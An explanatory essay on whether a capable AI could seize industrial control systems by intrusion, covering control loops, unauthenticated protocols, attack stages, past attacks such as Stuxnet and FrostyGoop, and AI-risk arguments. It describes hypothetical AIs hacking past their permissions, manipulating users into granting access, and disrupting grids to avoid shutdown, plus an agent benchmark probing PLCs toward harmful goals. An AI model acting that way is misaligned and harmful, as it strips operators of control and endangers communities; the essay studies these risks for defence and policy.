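# If AI can hack industrial control systems, does it matter whether it is authorised to run them?

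## Industrial control systems, authorised control and intrusion

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens and networks that run a plant or utility, such as a waterworks, power station or car factory. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which covers all computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Email servers, payroll databases and office laptops are information technology (IT). An IT failure usually results in lost data or working time, whereas an OT failure can cut off a town's water or injure people on site.

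Some operators of such plants now connect AI systems to them, and people disagree about how much control to hand over. Some argue that AI should be kept away from pumps and breakers. Others often reply that a capable AI could break into the control system anyway, so withholding permission protects little. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how a plant's controls work and what an intruder still has to do after getting in.

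### The control loop

For example, a pump might fill a tank that supplies a town with water. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands equipment many times a second. The PLC compares the reading with two levels that the operators have chosen, starting the pump below three metres and stopping it at five. When the level drops to 2.9 metres, the PLC switches the pump on, the water rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

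NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. The pump is an actuator, the general name for valves, breakers, motors and other devices that act directly on the process. The figures of three and five metres are set points. The PLC repeats one short routine, called a scan. In each scan, according to *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the PLC reads the sensor values, works through the control logic using stored values and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The physical process responds, and its response becomes the input to the next scan.

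Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings whatever the result, and in manual mode, people do all the controlling. Manual mode is an important fallback when staff no longer trust the automation, but some processes need faster or steadier responses than a person can manage, which is one reason automatic controllers exist.

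Several other machines surround the loop. Operators watch the tank on a screen, the human-machine interface, where they can also change the set points. Engineers write and load the PLC's program from a separate computer, the engineering workstation. Some controllers have a key switch, and NIST advises owners to leave it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device. A database called a historian stores past readings. If the utility has dozens of tanks across a county, a control centre collects readings from all of them by radio, telephone line or satellite and sends new set points back. This arrangement is called supervisory control and data acquisition, or SCADA.

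A dangerous process may also have a safety system, which is separate equipment that shuts the process down when it leaves safe limits. A water tank might have only an overflow switch, but refineries, chemical plants and nuclear plants have dedicated sensors, logic and valves. Owners traditionally kept this equipment physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one could not disable the other. Some modern designs join the two, which makes it easier to share information but weakens the separation.

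### The layers between the office and the pump

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort an industrial company's computers into levels. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Level | What sits there | In the water utility |
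|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Billing, email, planning |
| 3 | Supervision and records for the whole site | The historian |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's screen |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | The level sensor and the pump |

The levels are meant to lengthen an intruder's path. NIST recommends firewalls that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a laptop on the business network cannot connect directly to a PLC. Many companies add a buffer zone between office and plant, where outside users must first log in to a closely monitored machine. A stricter device, the unidirectional gateway, lets data flow out of the plant but not in.

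Real networks are often less tidy. OT was once isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but it has since adopted ordinary network technology so that managers can see production figures and vendors can service machines remotely. In CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), five US agencies warn that staff can misconfigure the divisions between networks and that intruders can bridge even an air gap, where there is no network connection at all. Intruders can also cross using accounts that work on both the office and plant sides, or through vendors' remote connections. The number of layers between an attacker and a pump therefore varies, and at some plants it is close to zero because a controller is reachable from the internet.

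### Why a controller accepts a stranger's command

Devices in a plant exchange messages under agreed rules called protocols, such as the widely used Modbus and DNP3. A message to the tank's PLC might amount to "set this value to zero". In many of these protocols, the message carries no proof of who sent it. According to NIST, "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level." A controller using such a protocol carries out any correctly formed message, whether it came from the operator's screen or from an intruder's laptop on the same network. The designers wanted reliability and uptime, and they could assume that anyone connected to the network was allowed to be there.

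On an office network, an intruder typically needs a software flaw or a stolen password for each machine worth controlling. In a plant that uses unauthenticated protocols, the intruder may need these only to get onto the right network, and can then control the equipment with ordinary commands. Patching the PLC would not help, since it is working as its makers intended. Skill at finding flaws is therefore only part of the ability to intrude on a plant, and an exposed controller or a working remote login can make that skill unnecessary.

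Secure versions of the main protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few operators use them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water, energy and chemicals, to find out why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises their answers. Upgrading a component could cost as much as the original purchase. Operators also feared delays. One standard for electrical equipment allows certain protective messages at most three milliseconds from end to end, and older devices might not check a signature in that time. Another worry among operators was that an expired digital certificate could cause a controller to drop an urgent safety message.

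Part of the reluctance came from many operators' mistaken assumption that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. Signing a message shows where it came from and that nobody altered it, and the content can stay readable. Interviews of this kind help explain why operators hesitate, but they can't establish how many plants remain exposed. CISA and the other US agencies state that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. Even where equipment supports the secure versions, owners often leave them switched off to keep old and new devices compatible. Industrial equipment stays in service for decades, so the weakness will not disappear soon.

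Sending a command that a controller accepts does not by itself give an intruder control of the plant. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same pump command may be a named item on one PLC and a numbered slot on another. A write can change a value that has nothing to do with the process, or it can change the right value but be overwritten when the control logic recalculates that value on the next scan. An intruder who turned off the tank's pump in this way might see it start again almost at once. Controlling the plant takes process knowledge, an understanding of how that particular plant behaves and how it would respond to different changes.

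### Getting in, then causing an effect

The usual description of an attack on a plant has two stages. In 2011, analysts at the arms company Lockheed Martin described an intrusion into an office network as a sequence of steps, which they called a kill chain. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) argued that such a sequence covers only half of the work of attacking a plant, and they added a second stage.

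Stage 1 resembles espionage. The attackers research the target, choose a way in, and gain a foothold (a first usable position inside the network). They set up a channel for sending instructions, preferably more than one in case the defenders find one. Then they explore, capturing passwords and copying documents. Engineering files on the office network, or at a supplier or contractor with weaker security, may contain much of what they need to know about the plant. The stage ends when the attackers have compromised the control system and can move on to attacking it. They can skip most of this if the plant's controllers can be reached from the internet.

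In Stage 2 the attackers use what they have learned to cause a physical effect. They first develop an attack tailored to that plant, normally from the data they copied and on their own premises, where the plant's defenders have little chance of noticing. Next they test it on identical or similar equipment, which they may have to buy. They then deliver it and trigger it, perhaps while feeding false readings to the operators' screens so that everything looks normal. Months can pass between the two stages, and some intruders never begin the second because they only wanted information.

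Assante and Lee concluded from the length of this chain that a well-designed plant network is easier to defend than an office network, since attackers must cross more layers and learn more before they can cause predictable effects. This advantage depends on good design. They said that connecting controllers to the internet, or putting the safety system on the same network as the ordinary controls, removes much of it.

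The model also dates from 2015 and is based on campaigns that human teams ran. Its two worked examples are the Havex spying operation and Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. The model doesn't specify how long a step must take or how many specialists it needs. AI might change both, and might change them more at one stage than the other. An AI that was excellent at Stage 1 but poor at Stage 2 could gain footholds in many plants and be able to do little with most of them.

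### Disruption, sustained control and damage

"Taking down" a power grid is different from "taking over" one, though people use the terms interchangeably. At least three effects need separate names.

Brief disruption means a service stops or degrades until staff restore it. In the water example, an intruder wipes the operator's computer or overloads the plant network with traffic, the pump stops, and a technician drives out and runs it by hand. Denial of control, NIST's term for operators being temporarily unable to reach their own equipment, often counts as brief disruption. The process may keep running in the meantime, though not necessarily in the desired state.

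Sustained control means keeping a process in a state the intruder chooses, for as long as the intruder wishes, despite the automatic logic and the people trying to correct it. An intruder who kept the tank at one metre for a week, despite every attempt to refill it, would have sustained control. This requires continuing access, an understanding of how the process responds, and a way to counter staff who unplug equipment by hand.

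Lasting damage is harm to equipment, people or the environment that restoring the controls does not undo, such as a burst main, a burnt-out pump or a chemical release. Attackers do not need sustained control to cause it. Running equipment outside its tolerances for a short time can be enough if the safety system does not act first or the attackers have disabled it.

Assante and Lee rank simply disrupting an industrial process as far easier than steering it to a chosen result, which they say is necessary for harms such as predictable physical destruction. They base this ranking on experience rather than measurement, but it fits how control loops work, since stopping a pump requires less knowledge of the plant than making it do something specific.

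A brief disruption can still affect a great many people. NIST gives the example of a power company that loses the radio network it uses to supervise its transmission lines. As a result, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance on the grid causes a blackout that spreads to refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

### Grades of authorised control

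An AI system has authorised control when an operator has deliberately given it power over plant equipment. The degree of control varies, which people often overlook when they argue about "AI running the grid".

At the lowest grade, the AI gives advice. It reads the tank's history, predicts that a bearing in the pump will fail next month, and recommends a replacement, but a person decides whether to replace it. Most of the uses that CISA and its partners list are like this. An AI that only advises doesn't need access to the plant network. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, with no standing connection back in, so that nobody can use the AI to reach the controllers. Such an AI has neither permission to run the pump nor a route to it.

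At the next grade up, the AI sets targets. It might raise the tank's upper set point overnight, when electricity is cheap, and lower it in the morning. The PLC still switches the pump on and off and can reject a target outside the range its program allows. Supervisory computers have long sent set points to local controllers, so an AI can take over that role with little change to the equipment below it. The AI's power here depends on how wide the permitted range is and on whether a person approves each change.

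At the highest grade, the AI has closed-loop command, meaning that it reads the sensors and drives the actuators itself, or rewrites the control logic, without a human approving each step. Some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for narrow jobs such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, is less suitable because it can be too slow for the control loop and can state falsehoods confidently. The nine agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They want a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation in every case. The advice is voluntary, so it is evidence of what security officials consider prudent in 2025, not of what every plant does.

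An operator can also withdraw the control it has granted, at least in principle, by disabling or disconnecting the AI. Intrusion means gaining access to a system without its owner's permission, so it comes with no agreed range, approval step or right to remain. Authorised access and intrusion can overlap, since an AI that is permitted only to advise but uses that position to reach the controllers has intruded, even though the owner gave it some access.

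### The question

An AI might want control of industrial systems to gain infrastructure leverage, which is the ability to cause, withhold or threaten physical effects on services that people depend on. The question is whether it would get about as much leverage without operators' authorisation as with it.

The question assumes an AI with that aim, acting for itself or for someone who directs it, and leaves open how likely such an AI is. Answering it means comparing how much the same AI could do with the same plants, and for how long, if operators had handed over control and if they had withheld it. Showing that an AI can break into some plant, or that some plants are secure, is not enough to answer the question.

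The answer may well depend on how much control operators would have authorised and on the effect in question. If they would only have let the AI give advice, a successful intrusion could give it far more power than permission would have. If they would have given it closed-loop command of a hundred waterworks, matching that by intrusion would mean gaining comparable control at a hundred different sites, each with its own layout and staff. An AI that could black out a district for an afternoon without permission might still be unable to hold a single water tank at the level it chose.

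## The view that intrusion would make authorised control irrelevant

Much of the advice on keeping AI under human control assumes that it matters where people deploy the AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the likelihood and severity of humans losing control of AI systems "depend heavily on where and how those systems are deployed". The report includes energy grids among its examples of critical environments.

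*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turns the same assumption into practical steps. It advises anyone deploying an AI to examine the setting, the AI's affordances (the resources through which it can affect the world) and its permissions (what it may do with them). At a waterworks, a network connection to the pump's PLC would be an affordance, and the right to change the upper set point would be a permission. The AI should get no more of either than its task requires.

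On the opposing view, refusing a capable AI permission to run the pumps offers no protection, because the AI could hack into the control system and run them anyway.

### The argument step by step

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full for industrial plants. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that several authors have supplied.

1. A capable AI can enter most plant networks without permission.
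2. Once inside, it can work out the protocols and process knowledge it lacks by interacting with the equipment.
3. It can do both cheaply, at many sites at once.
4. Therefore, withholding authorised control removes little of the AI's infrastructure leverage.

Exposed controllers and unauthenticated protocols support the first premise. The second conflicts with Assante and Lee's view that defenders have an advantage because attackers must study each plant. If an AI can learn how a plant works by trying things and watching what happens, it has less need for stolen engineering files and rehearsal equipment. The third premise rests on software being easy to copy. Few people understand both hacking and chemical engineering, but an AI with both skills could run as thousands of copies.

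Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if seized control is about as useful as granted control. Staff who notice an intruder can disconnect a pump and run it by hand, while a utility that relies on an AI to run its pumps may be slow to switch the AI off. A defender of the argument could answer that an AI with access to hundreds of sites could lose some of them and still achieve its aim.

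### Hacking in the literature on AI risk

An early version of the idea appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One was hacking, which the AI could use "for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure" and for escaping human control. The summary mentions infrastructure only in that phrase, and doesn't explain how an AI would steal infrastructure such as a power grid or what it would do with it.

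The idea is persuasive mostly because Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower could therefore outmatch all the world's defenders, so the first premise is true almost by definition. The definition doesn't cover an AI that is merely better than most human hackers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

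Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if it existed in enormous numbers. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 computing operations and running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. He wrote that so many copies might infiltrate the world's computers "to the point where they can disable or control most others' equipment".

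Karnofsky came close to the irrelevance argument when he discussed restricting AI. He expected companies to give AI a large role in the economy, perhaps including control of robots and weapons, but thought the danger would exist even without this. If people confined AI to a small share of the world's computers, a single AI could hack into enough of the others to copy itself and grow. In this scenario, the AI would take computing power without permission. Karnofsky wrote about servers, robots, drones and military equipment, but did not discuss power grids or waterworks. He still saw some value in granted control, since he thought AIs already operating military equipment might fairly easily defend territory.

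Carlsmith (2022) gives the clearest statement of the general principle in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He imagines a contractor called Bob, whose employer does not give him access to the company's bank account and who has legal reasons not to steal. If Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the account without the employer knowing. The irrelevance argument applies the same reasoning to a plant's control system.

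Carlsmith expected measures like withholding access to be important for advanced AI, provided that security and monitoring improved along with AI's abilities, and he suggested that other AI systems could help. He listed taking over automated infrastructure, such as electrical grids, among the things that hacking would make easier, but he added that an AI's skill at hacking has to be judged against the defences of its time.

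*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes both authorised and intrusive routes to control. Companies and governments might gradually cede control to AI for the sake of efficiency, or AIs might use hacking or persuasion to get into weapons factories. Closing one route could still help, since some AIs might be unable to use the other.

In one of the short fictional scenarios in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a model with a drive to acquire information hacks into enough computers to run thousands of copies of itself. It then disrupts power grids and communication networks to stop humans from shutting it down. Security makes some difference even in this story, because the largest data centres are heavily defended and the model has to get its computers elsewhere. The model also only needs to disrupt the grids, not run them.

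Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used a similar idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* to answer the objection that AI has no body. He wrote that AIs "can take control of existing robotic infrastructure" and gave self-driving cars as his example. Computers can control both self-driving cars and waterworks, but the two have little else in common.

### From general warnings to a technical case

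Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complained that writing on AI risk is vague about how an AI would cause large-scale damage. They proposed a more specific mechanism, in which a military builds an autonomous AI agent to attack an enemy's electricity, fuel and water and then loses control of it. They argued that specialised AI tools could already carry out the first six of the seven steps in Lockheed Martin's kill chain independently or nearly so. They called the last step, in which the attacker carries out the mission, the weakest link. They also argued that an agent with copies on many networks would be very hard to remove, which supports the third premise.

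Their case is less convincing for plants than for computers in general. The seven steps leave out Stage 2 of Assante and Lee's model, the part specific to plants. In the worked example, the agent attacks an electoral commission by deleting voter records and their backups, which does not require understanding how a physical process behaves.

Dubber and Lazar also answered the objection that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. They argued that an agent has less to interpret in network traffic than a robot does on a battlefield, because the traffic follows well-specified protocols with labelled fields. Messages to a PLC do have a well-specified format, but it may not reveal which numbered slot belongs to the pump.

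Zhou and colleagues tested whether AI agents could learn such details about a plant for themselves. They gave each agent the network address of a real PLC running a simulated process, a description of the process and a harmful goal. The agent did not know which protocol the PLC used, what its stored values controlled or what its program did. It had to find out by sending requests, reading values back and watching how the process responded. Agents reached the goal in a little under a third of the runs. Zhou and colleagues concluded that attackers once had to gather knowledge of a particular plant in advance, but that a capable agent can increasingly acquire it during an attack. They described complicated protocols and scarce knowledge as "eroding friction rather than durable security boundaries".

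This is good evidence for the second premise, and the nearest thing to a present-day technical version of the argument. But Zhou and colleagues do not conclude that intrusion would make authorised control irrelevant, and their tests could not establish it. In every run the agent could already reach the controller, which leaves the first premise open, and each run involved only one controller, which leaves the third open too. Their recommendations also assume that permissions are still useful. They want operators to limit which values a connected user may change, and not to let people issue commands automatically just because they can see detailed readings.

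### Why the third premise carries the most weight

The first two premises concern one plant at a time. An AI that could do only what they describe might seize a waterworks and threaten a town. That would be serious, but to gain much leverage over a country, the AI would have to repeat the intrusion at hundreds of plants.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is roughly ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Attackers might do this by physically damaging critical equipment, or by setting off a cascading blackout and keeping it going. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to either method. It found that the main constraint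 was the capacity to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

Both sides can use this finding. GovAI studied people who misuse AI. People find it hard to assemble and direct a large team of specialists, but copies of an AI might find it much easier. Carlsmith thought copies of one system might share information and coordinate far more effectively than groups of humans, and Karnofsky's estimate suggests there could be plenty of them. If they are right, AI could be especially good at removing the main obstacle to a national attack.

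Extra copies do not speed up every part of the work, though. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a powerful AI working at ten to a hundred times human speed, but he notes that the response time of the physical world may limit them. A tank takes the same time to fill however fast the AI works, and an AI that learns about a plant by experimenting on it must wait for each result. It could experiment on a thousand plants at once, but each experiment would give staff a chance to notice something odd.

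An AI might reduce that risk by being patient. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of the security company Frenos, thinks an AI inside an industrial network could map it quietly without the time pressure human hackers face (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Mapping a network quietly is probably easier than testing a pump quietly, because the pump's behaviour normally shows up on the operator's screen.

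The effort needed to attack many plants also depends on how much the AI must learn at each one. If a thousand waterworks used the same few controllers and similar layouts, a copy of the AI that had mastered one plant could pass most of its knowledge to the other copies. The AI would have to repeat much of the learning if every plant were different, and the third premise would then be much harder to defend.

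### The strong and weak versions

People who call authorised control irrelevant may mean that an AI would have the same leverage whether or not operators had given it any control. This is the strong version of the claim, and the weak version is that authorised control adds less leverage as AI improves.

The strong version oddly implies that a utility could put an AI in sole charge of a hundred waterworks without giving it any power it lacked before. No source cited above makes this claim about industrial plants. The claim is closest to true for an AI with Bostrom's hacking superpower, but even that AI would have to learn how the plants worked. GovAI adds that an AI able to help low-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so a national grid might not be the main worry by the time the strong version was true of it.

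The weak version has better support. Carlsmith's example of Bob implies it, as does the word "eroding" in Zhou and colleagues' conclusion. Even Stix and colleagues, who want operators to limit permissions, accept part of it. They warn of a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI either has enough access to cause a loss of control or "could independently acquire" that access. They add that an AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions, so that it would not need to break in or rely on an operator's considered decision.

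At any given time, the weak version may apply to some AI models much more than to others. Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. According to Sabin, three of the models produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while the strongest American open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in about 5%. The models only planned the attacks, so the results do not show how many plans would have worked.

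Authorised control will not necessarily matter less as AI improves, because what an AI could do with authorisation may grow as fast as what it could do without it. Defences against intrusion may improve too, and a more capable AI could do more with whatever control operators gave it. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to grant AI broader permissions over time.

If the strong version is true, limiting permissions does nothing to stop a power-seeking AI. If only the weak version is true, limits are useful now but may gradually become less so, probably sooner against brief disruption than against sustained control. Neither version applies to accidents. Stix and colleagues point out that an AI can cause harm through an ordinary malfunction, even if its goals are what its developers intended. Such an AI would have no reason to break into a waterworks, but it could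 still flood a street if it were authorised to run the pumps.

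## The view that authorised control still matters, and what past attacks needed

Whether intrusion could spread to hundreds of plants depends largely on how much an intruder has to learn at each one. People who think authorised control still matters can argue that this learning is the hard part, and that hacking skill does little to shorten it. An operator who puts an AI in charge of a waterworks normally tells it what the equipment is. The readings are labelled, and staff can explain why a certain pump behaves oddly in winter. An intruder has to work all this out alone while trying to avoid detection.

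Security researchers developed the argument before anyone applied it to AI. They wanted to explain why human hackers had so rarely used the many weaknesses they had found in control systems to break anything.

### What an intruder has to learn about a plant

In 2017, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi argued in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* that people describe attacks on control systems as both easy and impossible because the difficulty depends on the goal. Someone with modest skills can disrupt a plant whose controllers obey any correctly formed message. But making the process behave as the attacker chooses while the operators see nothing wrong requires "process comprehension", their term for knowledge of how the process works.

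They showed how much of it even a simple goal requires, using a small test plant. The plant had two water tanks, a PLC, an operator's screen, a historian and a separate unit that reported to a remote control centre. The goal was to make the second tank overflow by moving water into it from the first.

No single source described the whole plant. On an engineer's computer, the PLC's program had titles and comments that identified the valves. The copy on the PLC itself could be little more than a list of addresses, extremely difficult to interpret on its own. Settings from the operator's screen or the historian could supply the missing names. A piping diagram showed mechanical parts that control programs often leave out, including valves that stop water flowing backwards. An attacker who had not seen the diagram might plan a flood that the piping made impossible.

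Hiding the flood took more work. An intruder on an office network can erase log files, but that does not hide an overflowing tank. The attackers had to show the operator a believable false water level. They also had to deal with a second sensor, which measured the first tank and reported to the remote centre through different equipment. The falling level there would have revealed that the other tank was filling.

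Green and colleagues also described a way to falsify the readings inside the PLC, so that the screen would show the false level and the historian would record it without further tampering. This saved the attacker some work, but it required knowing the exact model of PLC and how its connections matched the equipment, and the remote unit still had its own sensor.

They concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption". Knocking the remote unit offline might work at every site where a utility had installed the same device. For the rest of the attack, the attacker would have to study each plant separately, because even two water treatment works differ in size, equipment and settings.

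The experiment shows what kinds of information an attacker needs, but the researchers were working on their own test plant, so it doesn't show how long a capable stranger would take. It also weakens the argument, because engineers keep most of the useful documents on ordinary computers, and Green and colleagues note that ordinary hacking tools can steal them. A skilled hacker can therefore get much of the information needed for process knowledge, but still has to understand it. An intruder who takes over an operator's screen gains even more, since the screen already labels the equipment and sends the right commands.

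### Know-how as the scarce ingredient

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* gives a more recent version of the argument. It draws on *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the security company's industrial team. Kaspersky's researchers described many attempts to interfere with industrial automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The article itself attributes this to a lack of engineering knowledge, which it calls the "scarce ingredient".

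Its best example is an attack on an Israeli food producer. An intruder switched valves in the refrigeration system to manual and held them open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The commands were easy to send, and the intruder's advantage was knowing where the liquid would go and that the compressors would not survive it.

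The article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers had finished the part that spread it on USB sticks, but the function meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure would only have added text to a settings file. An error in the check for its intended targets made the software delete itself before it reached that function.

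The article goes too far in attributing the whole difference between the two cases to domain knowledge. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of a programming mistake, which knowing more about water treatment would not have prevented. The article also says physical attacks are rare because many people want to destroy plants but few know how, yet it measures neither group. Some governments may know how and hold back for fear of retaliation.

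Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) puts more emphasis on weak defences. It observes that the organisations that suffered most had neglected the security of their automation, mainly for economic reasons. Small water utilities are a common example. Such neglect helps explain which plants attackers reach, while what they can do once inside depends more on their know-how.

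### How RAND treats control of physical systems

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined what an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, listed four requirements in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The AI would need to have extinction as its aim, control key physical systems such as chemical manufacturing, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without human support. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

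If operators' permission were the only way to get control of physical systems, withholding it would be enough to stop such an AI. Vermeer's summary does not specify how the AI would gain control. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND's requirement as the ability "to integrate with key cyber-physical systems", which could suggest access that people grant. But one of RAND's three routes to nuclear war is "unauthorized AI control" of nuclear decision-making, in which safeguards are weak and an advanced AI probably acts through cyber interfaces. RAND therefore appears to count intrusion as a possible way to meet the requirement, at least for nuclear weapons.

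This makes the study weaker support for restricting permissions than it first seems. It supports the claim that an AI must control physical systems to carry out the most extreme plans, but the AI might gain that control without permission. Causing extinction would also require far more than using infrastructure as leverage, since an AI could hold a country to ransom even if it couldn't survive the death of everyone in it.

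The requirement to survive without humans is more useful here. RAND's researchers expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people. To survive that, an AI would eventually need to keep a power grid running, which takes much more process knowledge than switching one off.

### The record of attacks on plants

Past attacks by human teams offer a rough test of the process-knowledge argument. If the argument is right, attackers who wanted a precise physical effect should have needed long preparation and specialist knowledge, while those who only wanted to stop something should have needed less of both.

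| Attack | Preparation | Physical effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, up to 2010 | Several years | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | Permanent for those machines |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least six months inside the networks | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Probably months | Part of Kyiv without power | About an hour |
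| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Probably in the company's network from 2014 | Two emergency shutdowns | Until staff could restart the plant |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | Nine months after first access | More than 600 apartment buildings without heating | Nearly two days |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least three weeks at some sites | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | No power cut |
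| Large Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Months | None reported | None |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | 11 days | Turbine and water treatment stopped | A short outage |

#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The security company Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months. Symantec later found an older version that was circulating by 2007.

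Stuxnet's developers needed to understand centrifuges as well as computers. The worm acted only when it found a particular arrangement of equipment. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges in ways that damaged them, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on similar centrifuges at its own nuclear site. Few attackers could run such a test. Even so, Stuxnet destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

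#### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

In December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the office networks through infected email attachments and spent months exploring. They then took remote control of the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers from the screen, much as an operator would, so they did not need to write software that could communicate with the substations.

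The attackers had still planned carefully. They damaged the devices that linked the control centres to the substations, and they flooded a call centre's phone lines. Green and colleagues explain that staff could have used customers' reports to check the readings on their screens. The blackout lasted only hours because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

A year later, attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv with more advanced software, usually called Industroyer or CrashOverride. It could send commands in several industrial protocols by itself, so nobody had to operate a mouse. The blackout was smaller and shorter than the first.

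One component of the attack was supposed to disable protective relays, which disconnect a power line when the current becomes dangerous. Its programmers had put the parts of the relays' network addresses in the wrong order, so the messages never arrived. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had expected staff to restore the power by hand while the relays were disabled, which could have wrecked equipment. He inferred this from the software and the sequence of events, so it remains uncertain. If he was right, the attackers were trying to cause lasting damage but caused only an hour of disruption.

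#### Triton

The attackers behind Triton targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They had to work out the manufacturer's unpublished protocol, and they used a previously unknown flaw in the safety controllers. With working software, they could have stopped the safety system from acting in an emergency.

In the Triton attack, the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down in June 2017 and again in August. The attackers probably didn't intend either shutdown. Staff initially treated the first as an equipment problem, and the second led investigators to the attackers' software. Investigators never established what the attackers planned to do to the process once they controlled the safety system, so Triton shows the difficulty of only part of an engineered attack.

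#### Lviv

In January 2024, attackers interrupted the heating in part of Lviv, in western Ukraine, during freezing weather. According to Dragos, which named the malware FrostyGoop, the attackers first gained access through a router in April 2023. No barrier separated the router from the heating controllers, which accepted Modbus commands without authentication. The attackers' commands caused the controllers to report false measurements, and the heating stopped working properly.

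FrostyGoop was much simpler than the software used in Kyiv in 2016, yet it interrupted a public service for longer than any other attack in the table. The attackers gained access nine months before the attack, but may have spent much of that time waiting for winter rather than preparing.

#### Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms across Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team. At many of the farms, control equipment still had its default passwords, which the attackers used to corrupt or delete its software. They had partly automated the work. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating.

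The attackers also had enough access to endanger power generation. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports a more alarming account from a senior minister, who said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. His figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant that the attackers targeted on the same day.

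At that plant, intruders had spent months stealing passwords and looking for control-system computers. In December, attackers used a program to try to wipe the organisation's data. It had started on more than 100 machines when security software stopped it, and a second version also failed. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were behind the spring and December intrusions.

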